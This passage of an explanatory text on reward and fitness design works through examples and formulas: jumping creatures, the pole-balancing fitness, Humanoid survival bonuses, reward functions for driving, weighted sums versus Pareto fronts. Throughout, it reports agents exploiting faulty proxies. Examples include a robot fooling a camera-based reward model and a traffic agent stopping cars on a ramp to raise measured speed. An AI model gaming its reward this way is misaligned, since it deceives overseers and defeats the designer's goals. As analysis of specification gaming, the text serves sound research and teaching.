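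Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped. He first scored the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. Many creatures jumped, about 7 cm for a body 15 cm tall, but others were static towers whose centres of gravity started high. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Each was a long pole with heavy blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

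Both of Krcah's scores used correct height readings, so this was again a wrongly shaped term. The second score was $\max_t h_{b_0}(t)$, where $h_b(t)$ is the height of block $b$ at time $t$ and $b_0$ is the block that starts lowest. The greatest clearance under the whole body, $\max_t \min_b h_b(t)$, would have come closer to what people mean by a jump, though a creature could still have gained some clearance by pulling up its legs as it fell.

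The robot that walked on its elbows is a different kind of case. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so it needed many different gaits. The team used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for the best solution in each of many categories. Here, each category was a combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the best solution was the fastest gait. The team assumed that the category with no foot contact would stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

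The experiment therefore used foot contact to sort gaits and did not penalise it. Lehman and colleagues classify the result as unexpected but valid, and a gait that doesn't use the feet could be useful to a robot with damaged feet. If a designer had penalised foot contact to get a robot that treads lightly, the same elbow-walk would have been unintended satisfaction.

### Balancing poles by shaking the cart

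Pole balancing shows how a designer can add a term to rule out a particular behaviour. A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep two poles, 1 metre and 10 cm long, upright on their hinges. In the hardest version, it receives the cart's position and the poles' angles but not their velocities, so a neural network has to infer which way the cart and poles are moving. Researchers used the task to test whether their methods could evolve networks that did this.

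The obvious score is how long the poles stay up. But a controller could also succeed by moving the cart back and forth quickly so that the poles merely wiggled, which does not require knowing the velocities. Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, introduced a new fitness function to force the network to compute them. Stanley and Miikkulainen, who used the same function in 2002 to compare methods of evolving networks, give it in full:

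$$F = 0.1\,f_1 + 0.9\,f_2, \qquad f_1 = \frac{t}{1000}$$

$$f_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < 100 \\[4pt] \dfrac{0.75}{\sum_{i=t-100}^{t}\left(|x_i| + |\dot{x}_i| + |\theta_i| + |\dot{\theta}_i|\right)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, for which both poles stay up. The cart has position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and the long pole has angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. The term $f_2$ is large when the cart and the long pole are nearly still and centred during roughly the last 100 steps.

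Suppose two controllers both last all 1,000 steps, but one shakes the cart and the other is steady. The four quantities in the denominator add up to 0.5 at every step for the shaker and 0.01 for the steady controller. The two would tie if scored on time alone, but with the new function the shaker scores about 0.11 and the steady controller about 0.77.

The formula has other loopholes. It ignores movement before the last 100 steps, so a controller can shake the cart for most of the trial and then settle. It also leaves the short pole out of the steadiness term. If a controller kept the cart and the long pole just as still but dropped the short pole after 150 steps, it would score about 0.68, far more than the controller that shook the cart but kept both poles up throughout. Few controllers could manage this, because the short pole falls almost at once if it isn't actively balanced.

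A high score also doesn't show that a controller can keep the poles balanced beyond 1,000 steps (about 20 seconds) or from a different starting position. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore describe separate tests for the best controllers, which had to balance the poles for 100,000 steps, and also for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. The successful networks from each of the three methods they compared averaged between 286 and 300 of those positions, less than half.

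Whether shaking the cart was unintended depends on what the task was for. Shaking kept the poles up, and someone who needed nothing more might have objected only to the wear on the motor. But it defeated the purpose of researchers who wanted to know whether their networks could compute velocities.

### Whether the top scorer is what the designer asked for

One could object that satisfaction is never unintended, because the designer wrote the formula and the search maximised it, so the highest scorer is by definition what the designer asked for.

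Lehman and colleagues report a dispute over whether the search algorithm or the scoring model was at fault. William Punch was working with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why their model allowed this. The physicists patched the model, then ended the collaboration after the search violated another law.

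Punch's team had a point, since nothing was wrong with the search. But the objection assumes that the formula was the goal, and the physicists' reaction suggests it wasn't. They wanted a new carbon structure and rejected results that scored as excellent in their own model. Krcah's tenfold improvement would likewise have been a success if he had wanted only height as his formula measured it.

People can also recognise a bad solution when they did not write the fitness function. Marc Schoenauer's group evolved models of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, using a standard criterion from geology. The group was delighted with the high scores, but an expert who looked at the layouts said they could not be taken for a solution "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

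Human judgement can even replace the fitness formula. Gruau and Quatramaran (1996), in *Cellular encoding for interactive evolutionary robotics*, evolved a walking controller for a legged robot by watching the candidates and assigning fitness by hand. This let them reward features that would have been very hard to detect automatically, and the resulting controller was faster than a hand-programmed one.

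A weakness of this reply is that designers' judgements are not fixed. Designers may discover what they want only when they see something they dislike, and two designers can disagree about the same behaviour, as with the shaken cart. Under this definition, whether a behaviour counts as unintended satisfaction therefore depends on the designer and their purpose.

Appearances can also fool designers. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera. From the camera's angle, it appeared to be holding the object, so a reward model trained on human judgements wrongly rewarded it.

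## Weights as exchange rates between terms

The designer of the room-driving robot hesitated between −0.5 and −2 for a collision. Neither number means much until it is compared with the weight on speed, which is +10. At −0.5, a collision lowers fitness as much as losing 5% of full speed over the whole trial, and at −2, as much as losing 20%. A designer may well have an opinion on whether avoiding one bump a minute is worth a fifth of the robot's full speed.

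### How a ratio of weights becomes a price

Take a score with two terms, $F = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. If a change in behaviour alters the terms by $\Delta g_1$ and $\Delta g_2$, the score stays the same when

$$w_1\,\Delta g_1 + w_2\,\Delta g_2 = 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\Delta g_2}{\Delta g_1} = -\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

This ratio is the exchange rate, the amount of the second term that makes up for one more unit of the first. If the first term is collisions and the second is speed, the heavier penalty gives an exchange rate of −(−2)/10 = 0.2. A behaviour that gains more than 0.2 of full speed per extra collision raises the score, and one that gains less lowers it.

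The same arithmetic explains why the driver and the spinning robot tied at a penalty of 0.8 points per collision. Driving instead of spinning adds 0.2 of full speed, which earns 2 points, and uses 0.1 more energy, which subtracts 0.4. Two collisions cancel the remaining 1.6 points.

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves it unchanged. Feldt's doubling of one penalty could reorder his brake programs only if the other penalties were not doubled too.

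The ratio of weights is a price per unit of each term. To get a price per unit of each measurement, the designer also has to include the slopes of the functions $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$\frac{dx_2}{dx_1} = -\frac{w_1\,g_1'(x_1)}{w_2\,g_2'(x_2)}$$

If both terms are proportional to their measurements, this price is the same everywhere. With a squared penalty it rises with the error.

Units matter for the same reason. A speed of 1 metre per second is 3.6 kilometres per hour, so a designer who makes that change of unit but keeps the weight makes speed count 3.6 times as much. A weight also has no effect unless behaviours differ in the term it multiplies. None of Feldt's 400 brake programs exceeded the cable limit, for example, so the weight on that term had no effect. To see how much a term can influence the outcome, the designer has to multiply its weight by the range of values the term takes across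 the competing behaviours.

### Five points a step for staying up

A simulated humanoid that researchers often use to test learning algorithms shows how misleading the raw weights can be. Farama's *Humanoid*, the documentation for its current version, describes a body with 17 motorised joints that should walk forward as fast as possible without falling. At each step of 0.015 seconds, it earns

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\|a\|^2 - \text{contact penalty}$$

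where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $\|a\|^2$ is the sum of the squared motor commands. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds. It ends early if the height of the torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres, which is how the program defines a fall. The contact penalty has a weight of 0.0000005, and the calculations below leave it out.

The weight on speed is 12.5 times the weight on effort. Each of the 17 commands ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so their squares add up to at most 17 × 0.16 = 2.72, and with a weight of 0.1 the effort penalty never exceeds 0.272 points a step. Driving every joint at its limit therefore lowers the score as much as slowing down by 0.22 metres per second. Staying upright adds as much as walking at 4 metres per second.

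Farama also publishes a version without fixed weights, *MO-Humanoid*, which reports forward speed and effort as separate rewards. Weighting them by 1.25 and 0.1 reproduces the standard task. For designers who bring their own robot, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with an effort weight of 0 and raising it as needed. Its example for a four-legged robot uses 0.001, a hundredth of the humanoid's effort weight. This difference doesn't show that effort matters less for the four-legged robot, because its motor commands may cover a different range.

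The bonus of 5 points has a large effect on which behaviours win. The scores below ignore the effort penalty:

| Behaviour | Distance | Score with the bonus | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges at 2 m/s, falls at step 50 | 1.5 m | 375 | 125 |
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 m | 5,000 | 0 |
| Walks at 1 m/s, falls at step 500 | 7.5 m | 3,125 | 625 |
| Walks at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 15 m | 6,250 | 1,250 |

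A humanoid that walks 7.5 metres before falling scores much less than one that stands still throughout. Walking at 1 metre per second, it has to stay up for 800 time steps to match the stationary humanoid's score. Without the bonus for staying upright, the score would follow the distance walked.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) ran into this problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method tries small random changes to a controller and moves its parameters in the directions that score better. They tested it on six simulated bodies, four of which earned a survival bonus like the humanoid's. They found that the bonuses led the search to controllers that stood still for a thousand steps, because a body learning to walk often falls, and each early fall forfeits the remaining bonuses.

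They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and put it back when they evaluated the finished controllers, so they could still compare their scores with other people's. Some of the resulting humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, all of which can earn the forward reward. The best averaged more than 11,500 points, which implies a speed of at least 5.2 metres per second if the speed weight was the same then as it is now.

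The bonus had also affected how researchers reported progress. They commonly counted the episodes a method needed to reach a threshold score. For the humanoid, one group had used 2,500 points and another 5,280. Mania and colleagues considered these thresholds meaningless for locomotion. A humanoid can reach 2,500 points by standing for half an episode. With today's weights, reaching 5,280 requires an average speed of only about 0.2 metres per second, while the threshold of 6,000 that Mania and colleagues used instead requires about 0.8.

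The humanoid's reward function isn't obviously wrong. A steady walker scores 6,250 and a controller that stands still scores 5,000, so a search that explored far enough would find walking. Mania and colleagues describe standing still as a likely local optimum. They suspect that the designers added the bonus to help controllers whose actions include random noise. Such a controller can't stand perfectly still, so it may be less likely to get stuck. But as long as the best available walker still falls halfway through the episode, it scores lower than a controller that stands still, even though a designer who wants locomotion would probably prefer the walker.

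Other designers have seen the same behaviour and changed the penalty for standing still. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a competition with a simulated human skeleton, one team found that the original penalty for not moving was so low that its agents just stood there. Moving at the right speed earned 10 points. The team multiplied the penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so standing still scored slightly below zero.

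Halting is still a problem in recent work. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a robot to cross stepping stones and balance beams. On the hardest terrain, a controller trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Stopping loses some of the reward for following the commanded speed, but a fall ends the episode and loses all later rewards. The designers added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the commanded speed.

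### When falling is the cheapest option

Removing the survival bonus creates a small incentive to collapse. A humanoid that stands still then earns nothing but still loses points for the effort of holding itself up, so it scores slightly less than one that collapses at once. With larger penalties per step, this incentive can determine the resulting behavior.

Suppose a robot loses 0.2 points at every step, perhaps because the designer wants it to hurry. A robot that falls at step 10 loses 2 points, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps loses 200. Unless the second robot earns points while it is up, the first scores 198 points higher. A constant of $c$ points per step adds $cT$ to the score of an episode that lasts $T$ steps. If every episode has the same length, the constant can't change the ranking. If the robot's behaviour can end the episode, a positive constant rewards it for prolonging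 the episode and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode early.

The designer can counter this with a penalty for falling, which in this example has to exceed 198 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 21 would be enough, because all the steps after the fall would have subtracted only about 20 points when discounted to the moment of the fall.

The problem is worst early in training, when a robot earns little for the task and triggers most of the penalties. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, describes a possible example. The reward of a home-made robot dog started very low and climbed to around zero, while the length of its episodes fell to almost nothing. The robot thrashed its legs as soon as it appeared, hit the ground and triggered a reset. A robot would behave this way if ending the episode early gave it the highest total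 reward, but a fault in the robot model could also make it fall.

The simulated arm's 100% collision rate in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* may have had the same cause. If the reward already included the constant per-step penalty when collisions ended the episode, each collision also prevented further penalties.

Designers sometimes need a penalty per step to discourage waiting. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to reach a target and gives the task reward only at the end of the episode. Penalties for torque, collisions and similar quantities apply throughout, and they are larger when the robot walks. Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot scores best by waiting before it walks. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty 100 steps later counts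 for only 37% as much. The designers therefore added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

*Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) similarly penalizes every step spent away from the target, and adds a constant penalty for falling. Without the penalty for falling, a robot far from the target could stop the per-step penalties by falling over.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies a less obvious version of the problem. In its training method, breaking a safety constraint doesn't end the episode outright. It raises a termination probability $\delta$, and the method multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$. With a task reward $r^+$ and a penalty $\lambda\psi$, the robot receives

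$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi$$

so a violation makes the penalised behaviour cheaper. If the task reward is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, the robot loses 0.8 points while it respects the constraint and only 0.4 if a violation raises $\delta$ to one half.

The designers make every term non-negative. Instead of subtracting $\psi$, they add a reward of $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. This reward is largest when the robot avoids the unwanted behaviour completely, so a violation can never raise the reward at that step. However, a motionless robot uses little power and makes no abrupt movements, so it receives nearly the full value of such rewards at every step. If their weights are too high, the robot has the same incentive to stand still as the humanoid that earns 5 points for doing so.

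### Clipping negative totals

Another way to stop robots from ending episodes early is to replace any step's negative total with zero, so that ending the episode never avoids a loss of points. The legged_gym training code for legged robots does this, and leggedgym-ex, a framework derived from it, has an "only_positive_rewards" setting that is on by default.

A side effect of clipping is that once the total reaches zero, further penalties don't change it. A robot that earns 1 point for following its command and incurs penalties of 1.5 receives zero, and it still receives zero if it moves more violently and doubles the penalties to 3. Clipping can also change which behaviour scores higher. Suppose one robot earns 0.5 points at each of ten steps, while another earns 1 point at nine of them and loses 10 points at the other, perhaps by slamming a leg into the ground. Without clipping, the smooth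 robot scores 5 and the rough one scores −1. If each step's total is clipped at zero, the smooth robot still scores 5, but the rough one scores 9.

*Shape Your Body* (2026), on robot design, still clips its reward in this way, but adds a small bonus for staying alive after the clipping:

$$r_t = \max(\tilde r_t, 0) + c_t\,w_4 T_4$$

Here $\tilde r_t$ is the sum of the other terms, $w_4T_4$ is the bonus of 0.05, and $c_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that also scales the penalties. A robot at the zero floor therefore gets more reward by standing than by falling whenever $c_t$ is above zero.

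The bonus doesn't restore the effect of the penalties. Following the command perfectly earns 3 points, and a second alive bonus inside the sum adds 0.05, so the robot can earn at most 3.05 points there. The penalty for tilting the body is ten times the square of the angle. If the angle is in radians and the penalties apply in full, a tilt of about 32 degrees cancels all 3.05 points. Beyond that angle, tilting further adds no effective penalty, and neither does any other penalised behaviour.

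### What a crash costs

Falling ends the episode, so the robot loses all the rewards it would have earned afterwards. A self-driving car that crashes also loses its future rewards, and designers who look only at the collision penalty can badly misjudge how a crash affects the total reward.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely. It compared a drive in which the car arrives, one in which it drives well but crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

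The table shows five of the nine:

| Task | Collision penalty | Arrives | Stays parked | Crashes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a city driving simulator | 0.00002 | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 |
| Following a planned city route | 1 | 1,200 | 25 | 599 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,330 | −31.4 | −120 | about −2,342 |

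Knox and colleagues print a score of −515.71 for the crash in the crowd. The table instead gives the value calculated from their formula, and that value also produces their final result.

The roundabout and the intersection both penalize a collision by 10 points, but only the intersection's reward function scores staying parked higher than crashing. On the roundabout, the car can earn 5 points every tenth of a second, so a crash loses about as many points as a delay of 0.2 seconds. At the intersection, the only positive reward is 1 point for getting across.

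In CARLA, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points for a total wreck, the same amount it would lose by stopping 0.02 millimetres short. Knox and colleagues report that the damage reading runs from 0 to 1. If it ran to 100,000, the same weight would deduct 2 points for a wreck. That equals the penalty for driving entirely on the sidewalk, but is still far too little to make staying parked score higher.

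All nine reward functions score arriving safely highest, because a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. A search that could find a flawless driver would therefore not select one that crashes. The exchange rates between terms matter when every available driver sometimes crashes, and the designer needs to know at what crash rates the reward function still scores driving above not driving.

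Knox and colleagues calculate this rate from an indifference point. Let $G$ be the total reward of a drive and $p$ the probability of arriving, with a crash as the only alternative. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful drives that pay for one crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crashes}}}{G_{\text{arrives}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

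At the intersection, this is 9.1/1.8, or about five successful crossings per crash, and $p$ is 0.835. To convert it into a distance, Knox and colleagues add the half drive that ends in the crash and multiply by the length $L$ of the route:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

The crossing is about 0.02 km long, so its reward function scores driving above staying parked as long as the car covers more than 0.11 km per collision. The crowd task is stricter, with $p$ at 0.962 and a threshold of 1.02 km. The other seven reward functions have no such threshold, because they score driving above staying parked even when the car is certain to crash halfway.

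For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far human drivers travel between collisions reported to police. Even under the crowd task's reward function, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver would be acceptable. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that teenager's. One of the nine came from a racing game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards don't apply. Police figures also omit many minor bumps, though probably not enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

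Knox and colleagues guessed the speeds and route lengths in these calculations and left out discounting, although nearly all the original papers used it. They expect other assumptions to give the same qualitative results, but the thresholds can change a lot. For example, with the same weights, a longer time limit raises the crash risk at which crossing the intersection still scores better on average than staying parked. Staying parked loses 1 point in a 20-second episode, at 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds. Where parked cars or other objects block the view, the designers allowed 60 seconds, so staying parked loses 3 points. If the crossing still takes four seconds, $p$ drops to 0.65 and the threshold to less than 0.05 km.

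The simplest repair is a heavier collision penalty, but it would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000. The comparison with the crowd task implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between collisions, or 100,000 crossings of the intersection, and each crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked.

A car trained with such a penalty may never learn to drive. It crashes often at first, so staying parked is its best option, just as standing still is for a humanoid that keeps falling. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a controller that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They note that the low penalty can only be temporary, because it becomes too lenient once the car drives well.

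These designers did not necessarily want a reckless car. Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the learned behaviour satisfied them. This can produce a good driver in the tested setting and still leave absurd exchange rates between terms in the reward function, which may start to matter when someone else uses it to train a different algorithm or trains for longer.

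Overlapping terms can also hide an outcome's effective weight. If one term penalises collisions and another repair costs, the car is penalised twice for the same dent. Knox and colleagues recommend splitting such terms so that each outcome counts once.

They also suggest stating every term in money, which would make the weights unnecessary. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing small reductions in the risk of death. Other terms are hard to price, such as the fear of a passenger whose car brakes later than expected, but a dollar price is at least easier to dispute than a weight of 0.00002.

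### Stronger agents and faulty scores

Knox and colleagues could find these faults without training a car. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on faulty rewards to see when the faults do harm. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the control of a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and one or more faulty proxies, for a total of nine proxies.

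They sorted the proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right terms at the wrong prices. An "ontological" one is wrongly conceived, in that it measures a different quantity from the one the designer cares about. A mis-scoped one measures the right quantity in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a merge. They then trained larger and larger neural networks on each proxy:

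| Kind of proxy | Number tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighted | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly conceived | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mis-scoped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong weight did harm in only one of four cases, but this is weak evidence that weights matter less than the choice of terms. Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, and a larger error in a weight might have done more damage. The boundary between the kinds of fault is also unclear. They count the COVID score that ignores political costs as wrongly conceived, but it could equally be called misweighted, with political costs given a weight of zero.

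The clearest example of a sudden change involves traffic. An agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward was for short journeys, but the proxy was for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it, because the behaviour changes in kind.

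Network size was only one way of making agents stronger:

- With longer training on a misweighted Riverraid score, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Larger networks had done no harm with the misweighted score for this game.
- With finer control over the cars' acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.
- With more testing for infections, the COVID agent had better information, and its true reward tended to fall slightly.

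Greater ability did not always lower the true reward. In another Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or flying anywhere.

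Whether the blood-sugar result counts as a failure depends on the prices used in the true reward. The proxy measured only the risk to the patient's health, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit was worth about 4,200 units. At these prices, the safer treatment cost more than it saved. A doctor who thought preventing a visit was worth more insulin than that might have called the same result an improvement.

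In most cases, agents exploited the proxy even though it was strongly correlated with the true reward. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which also covers proxies that correlate highly with the true reward. The theorem doesn't predict that larger networks will do more harm, though, and nine hand-picked proxies can't show how often they do.

Because the true reward may be hard to observe in practice, Pan and colleagues also built Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting bad controllers without it. The benchmark contains 74 trained controllers for the traffic and COVID tasks, and one of the researchers labelled 38 of them as problematic. A detector receives a trusted controller of moderate quality and must decide which of the others are acceptable. The three basic detectors they tried all measured how far a controller's choice of actions differed from the trusted one's.

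The researchers rated each detector by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad controller a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored from 45% to 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. They also measure only how much a controller differs from the trusted one, so they could flag a controller that drove much better.

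## Balanced behaviours that no weights can select

A designer who dislikes the winning behaviour can change the weights and search again, but sometimes no set of weights would make a better behaviour win.

Suppose the room-driving robot earns up to 10 points for speed and up to 10 for care, and the search can find three behaviours. The two weights add up to one:

| Behaviour | Speed | Care | Score, speed weight 0.2 | Score, speed weight 0.5 | Score, speed weight 0.8 |
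|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: races around and hits everything | 10 | 0 | 2 | **5** | **8** |
| B: drives at a moderate pace with some bumps | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: stands still | 0 | 10 | **8** | **5** | 2 |

If the speed weight is $w$, A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$. A scores at least 5 when $w$ is 0.5 or more, and C scores at least 5 when $w$ is 0.5 or less, so one of them always beats B. Weights that don't add up to 1 give the same result, because only their ratio affects the ranking.

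Yet neither A nor C beats B on both terms. Under the usual definition, given in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one behaviour Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and strictly better on at least one. A, B and C all belong to the Pareto front, the set of behaviours that no other behaviour dominates.

### The shape of the front

The reason is easiest to see on a chart of speed against care. For any set of weights, behaviours with the same score lie on a straight line. The winner is the last behaviour this line touches as it slides towards higher scores. The line joining A and C passes through (5, 5), and B lies on the side nearer the origin. Whatever the slope of the sliding line, it passes B before it reaches the last of A and C.

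If B had scored (6, 6), it would lie beyond the line from A to C and win at any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argue geometrically that, in general, varying the weights reaches all parts of the Pareto front only if the front is convex, which here means that it bulges outwards, towards better scores. If the front has a dent, no weights can select the behaviours in it. Das and Dennis described this limitation as already well known.

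When each extreme scores zero on the other's best term, as here, B can win at some weights only if its scores, each divided by the best available score on that term, add up to more than 1. B's total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so no weights select it. Changing the units of a term doesn't change these fractions, so rescaling can't help either. Changing the function applied to a term, for instance by squaring the shortfalls, can make B win.

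The same limit applies in reinforcement learning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some positive weights. The hull is enough for a designer whose preferences are a weighted sum, but other designers may want a policy that is on the front and not on the hull. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared several algorithms in discrete environments and concluded that functions that combine the terms into one score often approximate the front poorly.

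### Why tuning never finds the middle

The robot's behaviour changes abruptly as the designer raises the speed weight past 0.5. At 0.49, C scores highest with 5.1 points and the robot stands still. At 0.51, A scores highest with 5.1 points and the robot races into the furniture. A designer who keeps trying weights closer to 0.5 will never see B.

A jump doesn't prove that the front has a dent. B might score highest over only a very narrow range of weights, or the search might have failed to find it. To check, the designer can again score a moderate controller written by hand, this time at the weight where the two extremes tie. If it scores lower than they do there, it also scores lower than one of them at every other weight, because raising the speed weight increases A's lead over B and lowering it increases C's.

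Unlike the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found, this jump comes from a change in the weights and not in the agent's ability.

### Alternating between the extremes

A controller could switch policies between episodes, an option that *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes. By alternating between A and C, it would average (5, 5), which beats B on both terms, so one might object that B isn't worth having.

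The arithmetic is correct. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy which mixes two others in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ earns exactly the weighted average of their returns:

$$R(\pi'') = \lambda R(\pi) + (1-\lambda)R(\pi')$$

On the chart, mixtures of A and C fill the straight line between them. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the average returns of all policies, including mixtures, form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, whose corners are deterministic policies. If only averages matter, B is a poor choice.

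Even so, tuning the weights won't produce the mixture. At a speed weight of 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them tie at 5 points, so the score doesn't favour an even split. At any other weight, one extreme scores highest. The designer would have to find both extremes and combine them. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that combining the two end policies is the only way to reach a point on the edge between them.

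The more serious difficulty is that the alternating robot isn't balanced in any single episode. It wrecks the furniture one day and stands still the next, so its owner never gets the moderate driving that B provides every day.

Let $u$ be the value that the designer places on an outcome $G$. The designer can average the outcomes and then value the average, $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$, or value each outcome and then average the values, $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls the latter the expected scalarised return and points out that it captures how good each individual outcome is. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the designer values an outcome by the worse of its two terms:

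| Controller | Value of the average outcome | Average value of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between A and C | 5 | 0 |
| Always uses B | 4 | 4 |

With a weighted sum, the order of the two steps makes no difference. At equal weights, the alternating robot scores 5 and B scores 4 either way. A weighted sum therefore can't express the owner's reason for preferring B.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* suggests choosing according to how critical the decisions are. A company with a thousand delivery robots may care only about fleet totals, in which case a mixture is fine. A robot could also switch from A to C halfway through every episode. If it earns its points steadily, each episode would end at about (5, 5), and B would again look worse. But the robot would still be reckless during the first half, when someone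 could be in the room. *It's a matter of timescale* also covers scoring each time step separately, and under that scoring the switching robot's worse term is always zero.

### Scoring by the worst term

The simplest way to make B win is to use the lower of the two terms as the fitness. A and C then score 0 and B scores 4. The same rule works with more terms. The designer puts them all on a common scale and uses each controller's lowest term as its fitness.

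A designer who cares more about speed than about collisions can weight each term's shortfall from an ideal score. Researchers call this Tchebycheff scalarisation. In one common form, the search minimises

$$\max_i \; \lambda_i\,(z_i - g_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the ideal score on term $i$, $g_i$ is the actual score, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A, 5 for C and only 3 for B. B stays ahead at any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, one of the extremes wins, so the designer can still choose them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), which analyses several such rules for reinforcement learning, settles on this one because it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy and lets the designer's preferences control which one the algorithm learns.

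Worst-term scoring gives a controller that scores (4, 9) the same fitness as B, although that controller dominates B. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that the highest-scoring controller is always on the Pareto front if the score improves whenever one term improves and the others stay the same. Scoring by the lowest term alone doesn't meet this condition. Adding a hundredth of the sum of the terms to the score would break the tie, giving 4.13 to the better controller and 4.08 to B.

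The bootstrap problem can also return, because a robot that hits everything scores zero however fast it drives. The scales also set a kind of exchange rate between the terms, as weights do. If the designer measured care out of 100 and speed out of 10, care would rarely be the lowest term, and the robot could be much more careless without losing any fitness.

### Keeping the whole front

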